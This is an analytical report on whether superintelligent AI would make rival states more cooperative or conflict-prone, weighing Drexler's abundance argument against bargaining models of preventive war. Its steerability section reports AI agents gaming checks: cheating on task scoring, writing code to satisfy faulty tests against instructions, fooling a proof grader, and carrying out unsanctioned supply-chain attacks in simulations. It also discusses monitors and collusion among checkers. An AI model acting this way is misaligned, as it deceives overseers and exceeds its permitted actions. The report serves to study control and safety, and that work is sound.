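# Superintelligent AI and Strategic Rivalry: Would It Make Cooperation or Conflict More Likely?

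## What is superintelligent implementation capacity, and why might it change rivalry?

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most writing about it deals with the danger that people would lose control of it. A smaller literature covers whether states and companies with superintelligence would be more likely to cooperate or fight if people kept control of it.

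Writers disagree about whether a vastly greater capacity to build things would make conflict between rivals more or less likely. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology who later studied AI at Oxford, argues that it would weaken the motives for conflict and allow rivals to be secure at the same time, provided that decision-makers recognize this soon enough. In *AI Prospects*, the prospectus for his essays on the subject, he warns that those who miss the change may keep pursuing "obsolete goals", such as strategies that treat economic competition as win-or-lose. Other writers expect a state that is falling behind to attack while it still can, sabotage the leader, or join a race for dominance.

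### A resource, and what it buys

Drexler starts from the idea that intelligence is a resource and need not come as a single being with its own plans. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he suggests that people expect such a being because every intelligence they have met came from evolution, which kept only the organisms that preserved themselves. Developers instead select AI models for performance on tasks. They train a model, freeze it, and run copies in thousands of different roles, and no copy has to outlast its job. The idea goes back to his technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, are one of those services.

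He accepts that somebody could build a superintelligent agent with open-ended aims, but claims that high capability does not force anybody to build one. If he is right, superintelligence enters world politics much as oil or heavy industry did, and its effects depend on who has it, how much they have, and what they do with it.

The resource provides implementation capacity, which is the ability to take a complex system from first design through development and production to large-scale use, and to keep adapting it afterwards. Drexler discusses these stages one at a time in *The Platform*. Suppose, for example, that a mid-sized country wants ten million cheap interceptors to shoot down small attack drones.

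Design turns that vague wish into a specification (range, cost, what the interceptor must never hit) and then into competing proposals. AI models could generate and criticise thousands of them. In development, engineers build prototypes, test them and fix what fails; automated building and testing shortens each round. On production, Drexler points out that a single continuous-motion assembly machine can already put together more than 300 million units of one product a year, or nearly ten a second. Such machines are complex and make only one product, so manufacturers build them only for simple products with enormous markets. An interceptor has many parts and would need many machines. But if AI made it cheap to engineer special-purpose machines, far more complicated products could be made at speeds now reserved for small mass-market goods. Deployment covers transport, installation and use,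 and equipment that can explain itself in conversation would save much of the training. Adaptation begins when the attacker changes the drones' flight pattern. Monitoring picks up the misses, and the work returns to design.

The same five stages in the example could produce attack drones just as well, so nothing in the concept favours the defender. A country can also use implementation capacity to build machines, power plants and better AI, which give it more implementation capacity, so an early lead might grow.

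Drexler expects AI to get around many bottlenecks in technological progress by replacing whole processes instead of speeding up their parts. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect a more uneven advance, quick in mathematics and computing but slower wherever experiments are expensive or take time. They still expect a century of technological progress overall in less than ten years. They reason that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort, once it matched human effort, would keep growing at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued.

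MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask what the years from 1925 to 2025 would have been like at ten times the speed, with people thinking and conferring no faster than they did. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. So although they agree that such AI could bring great material abundance, they focus on new weapons of mass destruction and on the chance that whoever controls superintelligence seizes power. They and Drexler largely agree about how much AI could build, but it is doubtful whether human judgement could keep up with it.

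### Can anyone steer it?

Everything so far depends on the assumption that AI is steerable, meaning that it reliably does the tasks its operators set, within the limits they set. If it were not, a government would have to fear its own systems before its rival's, and the question of rivalry would be quite different.

Drexler thinks that the way AI systems are organised can keep them steerable even when nobody can vouch for the individual models. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes a structure he calls an agency architecture, which resembles how people already run large projects. In the interceptor programme, several planning models would propose competing schemes and criticise each other's. Humans, advised by further models, would choose among the schemes. Specialised systems would carry out bounded tasks, each with a budget and a deadline, and separate systems would monitor the work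 and report to humans, who could revise the plan. A system assigned only to deliver ten thousand motor housings by Friday has no reason to gather resources beyond that job, since exceeding its budget counts as failure.

The checkers might collude with the systems they check. Drexler argues that designers can arrange conditions that make such collusion fragile. Collusion is easy for a few similar systems that communicate freely and observe one another over many rounds, but hard for a large number of dissimilar systems with opposed tasks and limited communication, especially if one defector can expose the rest.

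Evidence from late 2026 bears on both the reliability of single models and the value of having them check each other. On reliability, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two Google models released within a week of each other cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), shows a wider spread across the industry. It gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and places open models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai among the worst performers.

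If the 0.8% rate is accurate, a project of a hundred tasks has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of containing at least one cheat. At 4.1% per task, the chance is above 98%. A checker that catches nine cheats in ten lowers the 55% to about 8%. A second, equally good checker lowers it below 1%, but only if its misses are independent of the first one's. The arithmetic therefore supports Drexler's argument as long as the failures are independent.

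That condition is the one in doubt. In Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), AI agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so anyway. In teams, 33% did so in the first round, when the file the teams used to share members' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected, was still empty. A follow-up experiment traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

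Drexler could fairly answer that these teams broke his rules. The agents had the same job, shared a record and played repeated rounds, which is close to his own list of conditions that help collusion, and none of them was an auditor. The result is still awkward for him in one respect, because opposed roles are a remedy for conspiracy and these agents did not conspire. In that first round they had no teammate's work to copy, but they reacted alike to the same sentence. Similar systems can therefore fail together without any agreement. Giving similar agents common instructions is also the easy and natural way to run a team, so his safer design would have to compete with a more convenient one.

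Results were more mixed at Google DeepMind, which set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to fool the program that graded the proofs. According to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026), the trick spread in 27 minutes, and 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating. In Drexler's scheme, one such report may be enough if a human reads it and acts.

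More capable models are also not always more reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran pre-release tests on a predecessor of Gray Swan's best performer, with the usual filters off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unsanctioned attack activity from this model than from earlier OpenAI models.

Some skeptics would say that all these tests miss the main difficulty, which is the planners. A model able to devise a national defence system that no human could have thought of must understand a great deal about people, rivals and oversight, so dividing the work into roles might just move the whole control problem into the planning role. Drexler answers that the division into roles doesn't determine how capable each system is, so the critics can be as capable as the planners, and that humans can reject any poorly explained plan.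 But catching a bad plan with an excellent explanation would depend entirely on the critics, and nobody has yet tested critics at that level.

Rivalry also strains this approach, because the step in which humans choose is the slow one. Drexler grants that a single agent may suit tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving, and parts of warfare are more like driving than like building a factory. In 2019 he argued that competition gives little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. That is plausible for choosing a war aim, but less so for defending a city against a thousand incoming drones. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists the circumstances in which people would want agents among the topics he says little about. He also concedes that keeping dangerous agents in check may take human coordination that is hard to achieve. This is somewhat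 circular, since steerable AI is supposed to make coordination between rivals easier.

It seems best, then, to treat steerability as a matter of degree. Some developers can steer their systems much better than others can, and a government may trust its own systems while doubting its rival's.

### Where AI stands, and who the rivals are

In December 2026 the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, on software and research problems that would take a skilled person hours or days. This work covers much of the design stage and, for software, much of the development stage, including the development of AI itself. The physical stages lag far behind. No government can get ten million interceptors just by giving an AI system the task, because people still run the factories, lay the cables and sign the contracts. The capacity that Drexler assumes is therefore near for design and software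 but distant for physical production, and rivals may have to judge one another's strength while that capacity is still uneven.

The chief rivals are the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China, whose developers include Moonshot and Z.ai. Middle powers such as Britain, France, Japan and India have less AI, but some control things the leaders need (the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines), and all are affected by the outcome. The leading developers are also actors in their own right, because they compete for customers and staff and decide what to build and release, sometimes before any government has formed a view.

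Vast implementation capacity could change what these actors want. An economy that could multiply its output many times over would offer many Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave someone better off and no one worse off. Drexler argues that getting a bigger share would then matter less than making sure the growth happens. This argument has less force for anyone who cares mainly about rank, because only one country can be first.

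It could also change what states fear. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe. The country with the interceptor factories may want only to protect its cities, but its neighbour sees that the factories could switch to making attack drones within weeks, and responds. The larger fear is that one actor will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to impose its will on all the others. Such a lead is easier to imagine if capacity compounds, though using that capacity to build strong defences might prevent it.

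Lastly, it could change what rivals know about each other and what they can credibly promise. Drexler holds that no one can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because secret progress and the outcome of a clash between AI systems are so hard to predict. He thinks this uncertainty ought to make gamblers cautious, but it might equally lead a government to act on its worst guess about a rival. Even well-informed rivals can face a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one side could not be held to it later. Suppose the leader offers to share the gains from its AI in return for peace. The follower would accept if the offer were binding, but both know that in five years the leader may be strong enough to ignore it.

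## Does sudden abundance weaken the motive to fight over shares?

When two states divide a fixed resource such as farmland, each can gain only what the other loses. Drexler thinks this kind of competition has driven conflict since tribes fought over land. His August 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* explains why shares would matter less if AI made the total vastly larger. "Paretotopian" is his word for futures that nearly everyone today would strongly prefer to the present.

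### From a fixed total to a thousandfold one

Drexler makes his case with diagrams, so the utility figures and odds below are this report's own calculations unless another source is named.

Drexler starts with two rivals, A and B, who each hold half of a total of 1. If A increases its holdings to 0.9, B's fall to 0.1. He then measures these changes in logarithmic utility, which assumes that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A gains 0.59 (the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.5) and B loses 1.61. B's loss is nearly three times A's gain, but A still has a reason to try to take the larger share.

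If the total grows by 50%, an even split gives each rival 0.75, which is a Pareto improvement. But A could take 90% of the new total, leaving B with 0.15, less than a third of what it had before. A's utility would then rise by 0.99, compared with 0.41 under the even split. Drexler concludes that even this much growth, which is large by the standards of ordinary economic policy, leaves each side with strong reasons to be greedy.

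If rivals A and B each start with half of a total of 1, and that total grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each of them 500. If A takes 900 instead, B still gets 100, or 200 times what it started with. In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler stressed that a 90% grab makes the other side poorer when growth is modest but leaves both sides far ahead when growth is vast. The crossover comes at fivefold growth, when a tenth of the new total equals B's original half. With logarithmic utility, an even split raises A's utility by 6.91 from its starting level, and a 90% share raises it by 7.50. An even split therefore gives A 92% of the gain from a 90% share, without taking anything that B would fight over.

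Drexler then adds the risk of conflict. Trying to take nearly everything will meet resistance that a reasonable offer would not provoke, and the extra gain is now too small to justify that risk. Each party does best by aiming for a division the others can regard as roughly fair. They needn't agree on what fairness means, because a wide range of divisions would leave all of them much better off.

This argument holds only if decision-makers face "what is in effect a single-step decision", a condition Drexler puts in a footnote. World output has typically grown by about 3.5% a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes 200 years. No government deciding whether to go to war considers the state of the world in 200 years. The argument can affect a government's choices only if the growth falls within the period the government plans for and the government expects it.

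In the same footnote, Drexler acknowledges a weakness in logarithmic utility. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would usually care far more about doubling that income than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, but the model treats the two doublings as equal. Drexler infers that the value people put on an outcome depends on their circumstances when they judge it. Another reading is that returns diminish faster than a logarithm allows, and it matters a great deal whether they do.

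### What the numbers support

Suppose first that a fight does no damage and only redivides the total, with 90% for the winner and 10% for the loser. Under logarithmic utility, winning gives 0.59 more utility than an even split, and losing gives 1.61 less. A rival should therefore fight only if its chance of winning is above 1.61/(0.59 + 1.61), or 73%. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the total. A rival who is 80% sure of winning has as much reason to fight over 1,000 as over 1, so abundance alone does not weaken the motive.

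Suppose that a fight could wreck the growth. A can accept an even split, or it can try to take 90% at the risk of sending both sides back to their original 0.5. If the total grows by a factor G and the chance of ruin is r, an actor with logarithmic utility is indifferent when (1 − r) × ln(1.8G) = ln G, so the largest risk it would accept is ln 1.8 / ln(1.8G). The table gives this limit for logarithmic utility and two alternatives. With linear utility, each extra unit is worth the same however much the actor already has. With a utility of −1/c, where c is the actor's holdings, satisfaction approaches a ceiling as holdings grow.

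| Growth of the total | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility | Utility of −1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 71% | 59% | 47% |
| 10 times | 47% | 20% | 5% |
| 100 times | 45% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 times | 44% | 8% | 0.04% |

Drexler's argument depends on diminishing returns and on conflict endangering the growth itself. If both hold, the effect is large. A rival with logarithmic utility would accept a 59% risk of ruin when growth is modest but only 8% when it is vast. A rival with linear utility would still accept 44%, so conflict would remain possible.

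Tenfold growth is enough to produce much of the effect, so the argument doesn't depend on thousandfold growth. But growth can also be too small. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that technological progress raised average incomes by around 1% a year over the last century. That compounds to about a 2.7-fold increase. If AI only produced a similar gain in ten years, a rival with logarithmic utility would still accept a 37% risk.

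The same formula shows why Drexler insists on a single decision. Ten doublings multiply the total by about a thousand. A government that decided on each doubling separately, with only that doubling at stake, would accept a 46% risk every time.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a 2013 review of Drexler's book on advanced manufacturing, that Drexler assumed the technology would arrive suddenly without arguing that it would. Hanson pointed out that a technology that can make things quickly need not itself arrive quickly. AI has since weakened this objection, partly because of Hanson's own later estimate. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites his view that cheap human-level machine intelligence could plausibly raise world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years.

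Abundance adds less deterrence where war is already ruinous, because fear of the war itself already provides much of it. Suppose a failed grab leaves each side with a tenth of its original holdings, as a nuclear exchange might. With no growth, a rival with logarithmic utility would accept up to a 20% risk of failure. Thousandfold growth would lower that to 6%.

Growth can also deter a fight that wouldn't put the growth itself at risk, if the loser would get almost none of the gains. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, works through such a case in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The United States and China each hold 10 units, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. Under logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth the same to each country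 as a certain 100 units, while an even deal would give each 5,000. Each country should prefer the even deal unless its chance of winning is above about 92%. In the same contest without growth, where the winner takes 19 units and the loser keeps 1, the threshold would be 78%.

Such a deal is more useful while neither side knows who will win. Forethought calculates that at even odds, 9,800 of the 10,000 units are left over after giving both sides just enough to prefer a deal to the race. If one side's chance of winning rises to 99%, only 879 are left. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that while nobody knows who will build superintelligence, most actors should welcome a scheme that shares some of the gains, as a form of insurance. Both arguments assume that the parties could hold each other to the deal later, which may be impossible if power shifts fast.

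### Rank and power over others

Positional goods, such as rank, are things people value for having more of them than others do. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), which discusses Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel counts them among the things that would stay scarce even if people could turn a mountain into a pile of candy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but cites a forthcoming paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal, *The mirage of abundance*, which argues that AI cannot end scarcity.

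Hanson doubted that anyone would feel they had enough. He wrote that most economists have given up on the idea that people stop wanting more at some level of income, and that nations with less energy or worse designs would feel poor by comparison and struggle to catch up. Drexler replied that he had meant the vital interests of states, which differ from the desires of individuals. Hanson found it hard to imagine a state that did not care about resources when its citizens cared greatly about them.

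In his later essay, Drexler concedes that people's concern for relative status can limit cooperation, but he thinks growth softens the problem because people can keep their rank while everyone becomes rich. In the 2018 talk, he imagined billionaires staying on top and building starships while the world's poor stayed at the bottom with only orbital spacecraft. This might well satisfy people who want to keep the rank they have, but it doesn't help when two governments both want to be first.

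How much this weakens Drexler's argument depends on how much a government cares about rank. Suppose it gives half its weight to the logarithm of its holdings and half to the logarithm of its share. With thousandfold growth, it would accept a 15% risk of ruin, up from 8%. With nine-tenths of the weight on its share, it would accept a 46% risk. A government that cared only about its share would lose nothing by wrecking the growth, since it would still have its half. Drexler's argument can therefore hold when governments care moderately about rank, but it fails when a leader is obsessed with being first.

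Power over others is a harder case, and Drexler himself calls it "problematic." Most people may not want much of it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a typical person would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. But the leaders of governments and large companies are not a random sample of people, and some of them rose to the top by taking this kind of gamble.

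Even a state with no wish to dominate may want power for its own protection, because a richer neighbour can buy more weapons. Drexler replies that one actor's resources need not threaten another, because even very unequal rivals can establish defensive stability. In that condition, defences are strong enough that no side gains by attacking. He doesn't argue for this claim in the essay, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he says that abundance deals with motivation but leaves security unsolved. If he is wrong about defence, a state's safety depends on its share of total resources, and fighting for that share would be rational however large the total became.

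### Territory and belief

States have often fought over territory for what it contained. Drexler predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd once everyone expected great abundance. That is reasonable for fish and gas, which a much richer economy could replace or do without. But shipping lanes also have military value, and some land matters to people because of its history. Even an economy a thousand times larger would not add to the supply of such places, which include Taiwan and Jerusalem.

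Drexler thinks a struggle for resources underlies many conflicts over religion, ethnicity and grievance, but he concedes that these conflicts no longer depend on it. Even if competition for resources vanished, he writes in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, its effects would "persist indefinitely". So he claims only that abundance removes one cause of war, and it's hard to say how many wars would remain.

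Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that competitors with different values may each do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives an example in which one group wants to fill the Milky Way with a society much like a familiar utopia, and another wants to create as much wellbeing as possible anywhere. If the first group takes our galaxy and the second takes all the others, both get nearly everything they want.

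The trade works because the two groups want different things. In the essay's contrasting example, two believers both put worship first but worship different gods. They have little to offer each other because no single act can serve both. By this reasoning, a communist state and a liberal one might settle more easily than two claimants to the same holy city. A settlement becomes harder if one side objects on ideological grounds to what the other does at home, since growth would give the other side more resources to do it. Extortion is also a danger, because someone who knows what a rival finds abhorrent can threaten to do it. Forethought warns that carrying out such threats even on a small scale could destroy much of the value that bargaining creates.

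### Actors who keep wanting more

The table showed that a linear actor remains willing to take huge risks at any level of growth. Such an actor might be a movement that wants to settle as many star systems as possible, or a ruler who always wants more monuments. Forethought considers these desires coherent, even when they are selfish. For example, someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000.

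Abundance might even make people's preferences more linear, meaning that the value they place on an extra dollar falls less as they get richer. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that very rich people would quickly satisfy their limited wants and then spend the rest of their money on any wants that have no limit. In its illustration, a person's utility is the square root of the dollars they spend on ordinary consumption, plus 0.025 for each dollar they spend on simulated copies of themselves. Beyond the first $400, all their selfish spending goes on the copies.

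In the ruin test, suppose someone with these preferences starts with $100 and an even split would give them a thousand times as much. If they cared only about ordinary consumption, they would accept a 26% risk of ruin to try to take 90%. Adding their small taste for copies raises that to 44%, the same as for an actor with linear preferences. A taste too minor to notice in a poor world could therefore determine behaviour in a rich one, which is almost the reverse of what Drexler expects.

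Drexler and Forethought therefore disagree about what people would want once they were enormously rich. Drexler observes that the chance to double a huge windfall motivates most people far less than the chance to double their present wealth. He adds that some desires have a natural limit and that information goods, which many people can use at once, will make up more of what people want. Forethought points out that billionaires, whose combined wealth is about $16 trillion, give away only around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return. This shows that the very rich keep wealth they could easily spare, but not that they would risk losing it all to get more, as a linear actor would.

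Rivals with linear utility can still bargain, but have much less room to do so. Suppose a fight would destroy nothing and leave the winner with 900 of 1,000 units and the loser with 100, and both sides agree that A has a 70% chance of winning. If both have linear utility, A will accept no less than 660 and B no less than 340, which together use up the total. If both have logarithmic utility, A will accept 466 and B 193, leaving about a third of the total to negotiate over. A slight disagreement about the odds could therefore prevent a deal in the linear case, but not in the logarithmic one.

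Forethought also describes how linear actors could gain by cooperating. Suppose a million people each value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as some good they all share, such as the creation of happy civilisations. If they all spend everything on the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have bought alone, and is a thousand times better off. But this multiplier equals the number of people who cooperate. Two rival powers would only double what each could buy alone, so to benefit, both would have to value the shared good at least half as much as their private aims.

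Actors willing to gamble may also end up in charge. Forethought expects cautious people to trade away most of their resources to people who value resources linearly and are readier to take risky bets with higher rewards. But that would happen mostly after the transition to superintelligence. During the transition, today's politicians and generals are more likely to decide on war or peace, and most of them probably think more about their country's survival than about how many galaxies it might own.

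### Who inside a state gets the gains

So far this section has treated A and B as single actors, each with one set of preferences. Real states divide their gains among rulers, owners and everyone else, and a thousandfold national gain could leave many citizens with nothing. Bostrom and colleagues point out that AI could raise the share of income going to owners of capital, because it would replace so much labour. It could also automate policing and surveillance. A regime with these tools would need less support from the public or the wider elite, so its members could keep more of the national output for themselves.

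When a few people hold power, the decision to fight may depend more on how much they value extra wealth than on how much the public does. The public may have a great deal to lose if a war wrecks the growth, but may not get to decide. A ruler who already has palaces and the best doctors might gain little from a richer country and lose everything in a settlement that let foreign inspectors in or gave rivals at home a chance to organise. But a ruling group that expects to own most of the new economy also has the most to lose from a ruinous war. Concentrated power could make a state more cautious or more reckless, depending on whether its leaders feel secure.

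Drexler said in 2018 that preserving everyone's relative position while reducing oppression was harder than ending poverty, though he thought it possible. Abundance does at least make ending poverty cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if world output grew 50 to 75 times, 5% of it would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. They argue that it may hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1% or 10% of its output, as long as it gives something. But if a government no longer needed its people's work or consent, even that much would depend on its willingness to give.

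## Could a fast shift in power lead to preventive war?

If nothing obliges a rich government to share with its own citizens, even less obliges it to share with a rival it has overtaken. The rival may see this coming and decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. A war started now to avoid facing a stronger rival later is a preventive war. (In a preemptive war, by contrast, the attacker thinks the other side is about to strike.)

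### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War between rational states needs explaining because fighting is so wasteful. If two states fight over a province, they end up dividing it somehow, but only after losing soldiers and money and destroying part of the province. Both would have been better off agreeing to the same division at the start. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) used a simple model to show that, under very broad conditions, there are settlements that both sides would prefer to a destructive and risky fight.

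Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause losses of a to A and b to B. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer to war any split that gives A more than p − a and less than p + b. For example, if A has a 70% chance of winning and each side's losses would be 0.2, both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.9. This is the bargaining range, and its width equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. It always exists if war causes losses, the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake.

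Greed and hostility therefore can't explain a war by themselves. They explain why A wants more of the prize, but not why A and B fail to agree on a split inside the range. Fearon found essentially two explanations for this failure between rational states. The first is private information. Each side knows its own strength better than the other does and has reasons to bluff, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. The second is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both sides agree exactly on who would win.

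A shift in power can lead to preventive war because nothing would hold a rising state to a promise not to use its new strength to demand more. Its rival may fight now to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once it was weaker, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this mechanism is general. For peace to last, each state must always receive at least what it could get by fighting. If power shifts quickly, one state's claim based on its strength today and the other's claim based on its strength tomorrow can add up to more than there is to divide, so no series of settlements can satisfy both. Slow shifts are less dangerous because the two sides can adjust the terms a little each year. Powell applied the same reasoning to surprise attacks and to disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger.

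Powell also used the commitment problem to explain fights over things that can't be divided, such as a holy city. The two sides could avoid a war by drawing lots, with odds that matched each side's chance of winning. But the loser could still refuse to give up the city, so on Powell's account the real obstacle is that neither side can commit to accepting the result.

Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but don't guarantee it. He compared explaining why one crisis ends in war and a similar one doesn't to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon's model can help identify what raises the danger of war, but it can't predict a particular war.

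### How a larger prize can make things worse

In an example constructed for this report, a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, divide one prize today and another tomorrow, each worth 1. D would win a war today with probability 0.7 but a war tomorrow with probability 0.1. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner of a war today takes both prizes. Both states have linear utility, and the stronger state sets the terms of any deal.

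War today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to D. If D keeps the peace, R can give it at most the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. R will offer nothing tomorrow, because fighting then would be worth less than nothing to D (0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1). D therefore fights. R would much prefer to promise D a share of tomorrow's prize, but D could not enforce that promise. The result depends on the size of the shift. D would stay at peace if it expected to keep more than a 40% chance of winning tomorrow.

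If AI raises tomorrow's prize to 1,000 and nothing else changes, war today is worth 0.7 × 1,001 − 0.2, or about 700, to D. Under peace, D gets 1 today, and tomorrow R has to offer the 99.8 that D could expect from fighting then. Peace is worth about 101 in total, so war is worth almost seven times as much. The last column of the table gives the highest chance of war destroying tomorrow's prize at which D would still attack.

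| Tomorrow's prize | Value of war today | Value of peace | Risk of ruin D would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 29% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 81% |
| 100 | 70.5 | 10.8 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 700.5 | 100.8 | 86% |

Drexler argued that abundance makes rivals cautious because each can expect to become very rich without fighting. Here abundance has the opposite effect because D expects R to keep most of the gains. R can't buy D off in advance either, because the future wealth doesn't exist yet and the current prize is tiny by comparison.

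When the prize is this large, even a small decline in D's chance of winning can make war worth more to D than peace. If that chance fell only from 70% to 69%, peace would be worth about 691 and war still about 700. But D's motive would then be very weak. A 1.4% chance that war would wreck the new wealth would be enough to deter D, so D would run large risks only if the shift were large.

Diminishing returns weaken the motive for preventive war because D would settle for much less. Suppose D has logarithmic utility, and that victory today would bring it 1,000 units and defeat would leave it with 1. D would then value a 70% chance of victory as much as a certain 126 units, compared with about 700 under linear utility. R could keep the peace by guaranteeing D an eighth of the new wealth. R would also have less reason to break its word. If R also has logarithmic utility and starts with 1 unit,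 honouring the guarantee would reduce its gain in utility by only about 2%.

However, D must believe the guarantee. Caution makes D willing to settle for less, so tomorrow, with only a 10% chance of winning, it would accept as little as 2 units rather than fight. If D expects R to offer only that much, it will still accept an 86% risk of ruin today, because its caution lowers the value of fighting and of tomorrow's bad peace in the same proportion. Diminishing returns therefore make preventive war less likely only if D expects R to offer more than the minimum D would accept.

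R could also hand over some of the means of growth now, such as advanced chips, trained models or shares in its AI companies. That would reduce the shift in power, so less would depend on promises. But the rival might use the chips against R.

### Can a rising power bind itself?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". Governments usually reassure rivals with a costly signal, such as a public pledge that they could not break without damaging their reputation. Patell and Guest find two reasons why such signals work badly in this case.

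One is that the loss from breaking a promise must outweigh what even an aggressive government could gain after the shift. In the example above, R would gain about 600 units by breaking a promise to give D 700, while everything it could put at risk today is worth 1. Patell and Guest observe that sums that look enormous now might seem trivial after massive economic growth. A damaged reputation might not matter much either. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States benefits, and other states can punish the breach only if they still have the power to do so.

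The other reason is that a signal that reveals a government's intentions today can't guarantee what they will be later. A rival might believe that today's president has no wish to dominate anyone and still worry about the next one, or about how the prospect of overwhelming power would change the current one.

Patell and Guest conclude that commitment is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain such power. They are more hopeful about measures that would make trampling hard or impossible, though many of these depend on speculative technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that advanced AI might itself help states make binding commitments. Better ways to check a rival's promises would also help, if the state doing the checking could still respond to a violation.

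The problem becomes easier when a rival is unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it to trample others. If the rival gives each of these an even chance, the chance of being trampled is one in eight, and a modest signal of reassurance might lower it enough to make war a bad choice. Patell and Guest add that reassurance needs to last only until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength. They also argue that the danger of preventive war remains even though American companies, not the government, are building the technology, because rivals may assume the two are closely linked. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

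### How fast could AI shift power?

Economic growth seldom upsets the balance of power in a few years. Two countries that both grow at 3% stay the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, would change this. If output can buy more AI and robots, which produce more output, the growth rate may keep rising. Forethought models this as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. In this model, the larger economy grows faster, so the gap widens without aggression or broken rules.

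Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. Under this equation, the larger bloc's share rises only to 67% by the time its output has doubled. After four doublings, its output has grown sixteenfold while the smaller bloc's has grown less than threefold, and its share is 90%. The first doubling takes longer than the next three put together. Governments in the smaller bloc would therefore get a weak warning at first and have little time to act once the trend was obvious. Physical capital might double about once a year after AGI, according to an estimate published by Forethought. At that rate, four doublings would fit within one American presidential term.

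The leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, because the others could trade among themselves. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Forethought doubts that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world, mainly because technology spreads. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI system might direct workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. Forethought thinks the leader could outgrow the world only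 through a large, coordinated effort to block this spread. The spread of technology could lower the risk of war by slowing the shift in power, but a government that tried hard to stop it would give its rivals a visible reason to fear that government.

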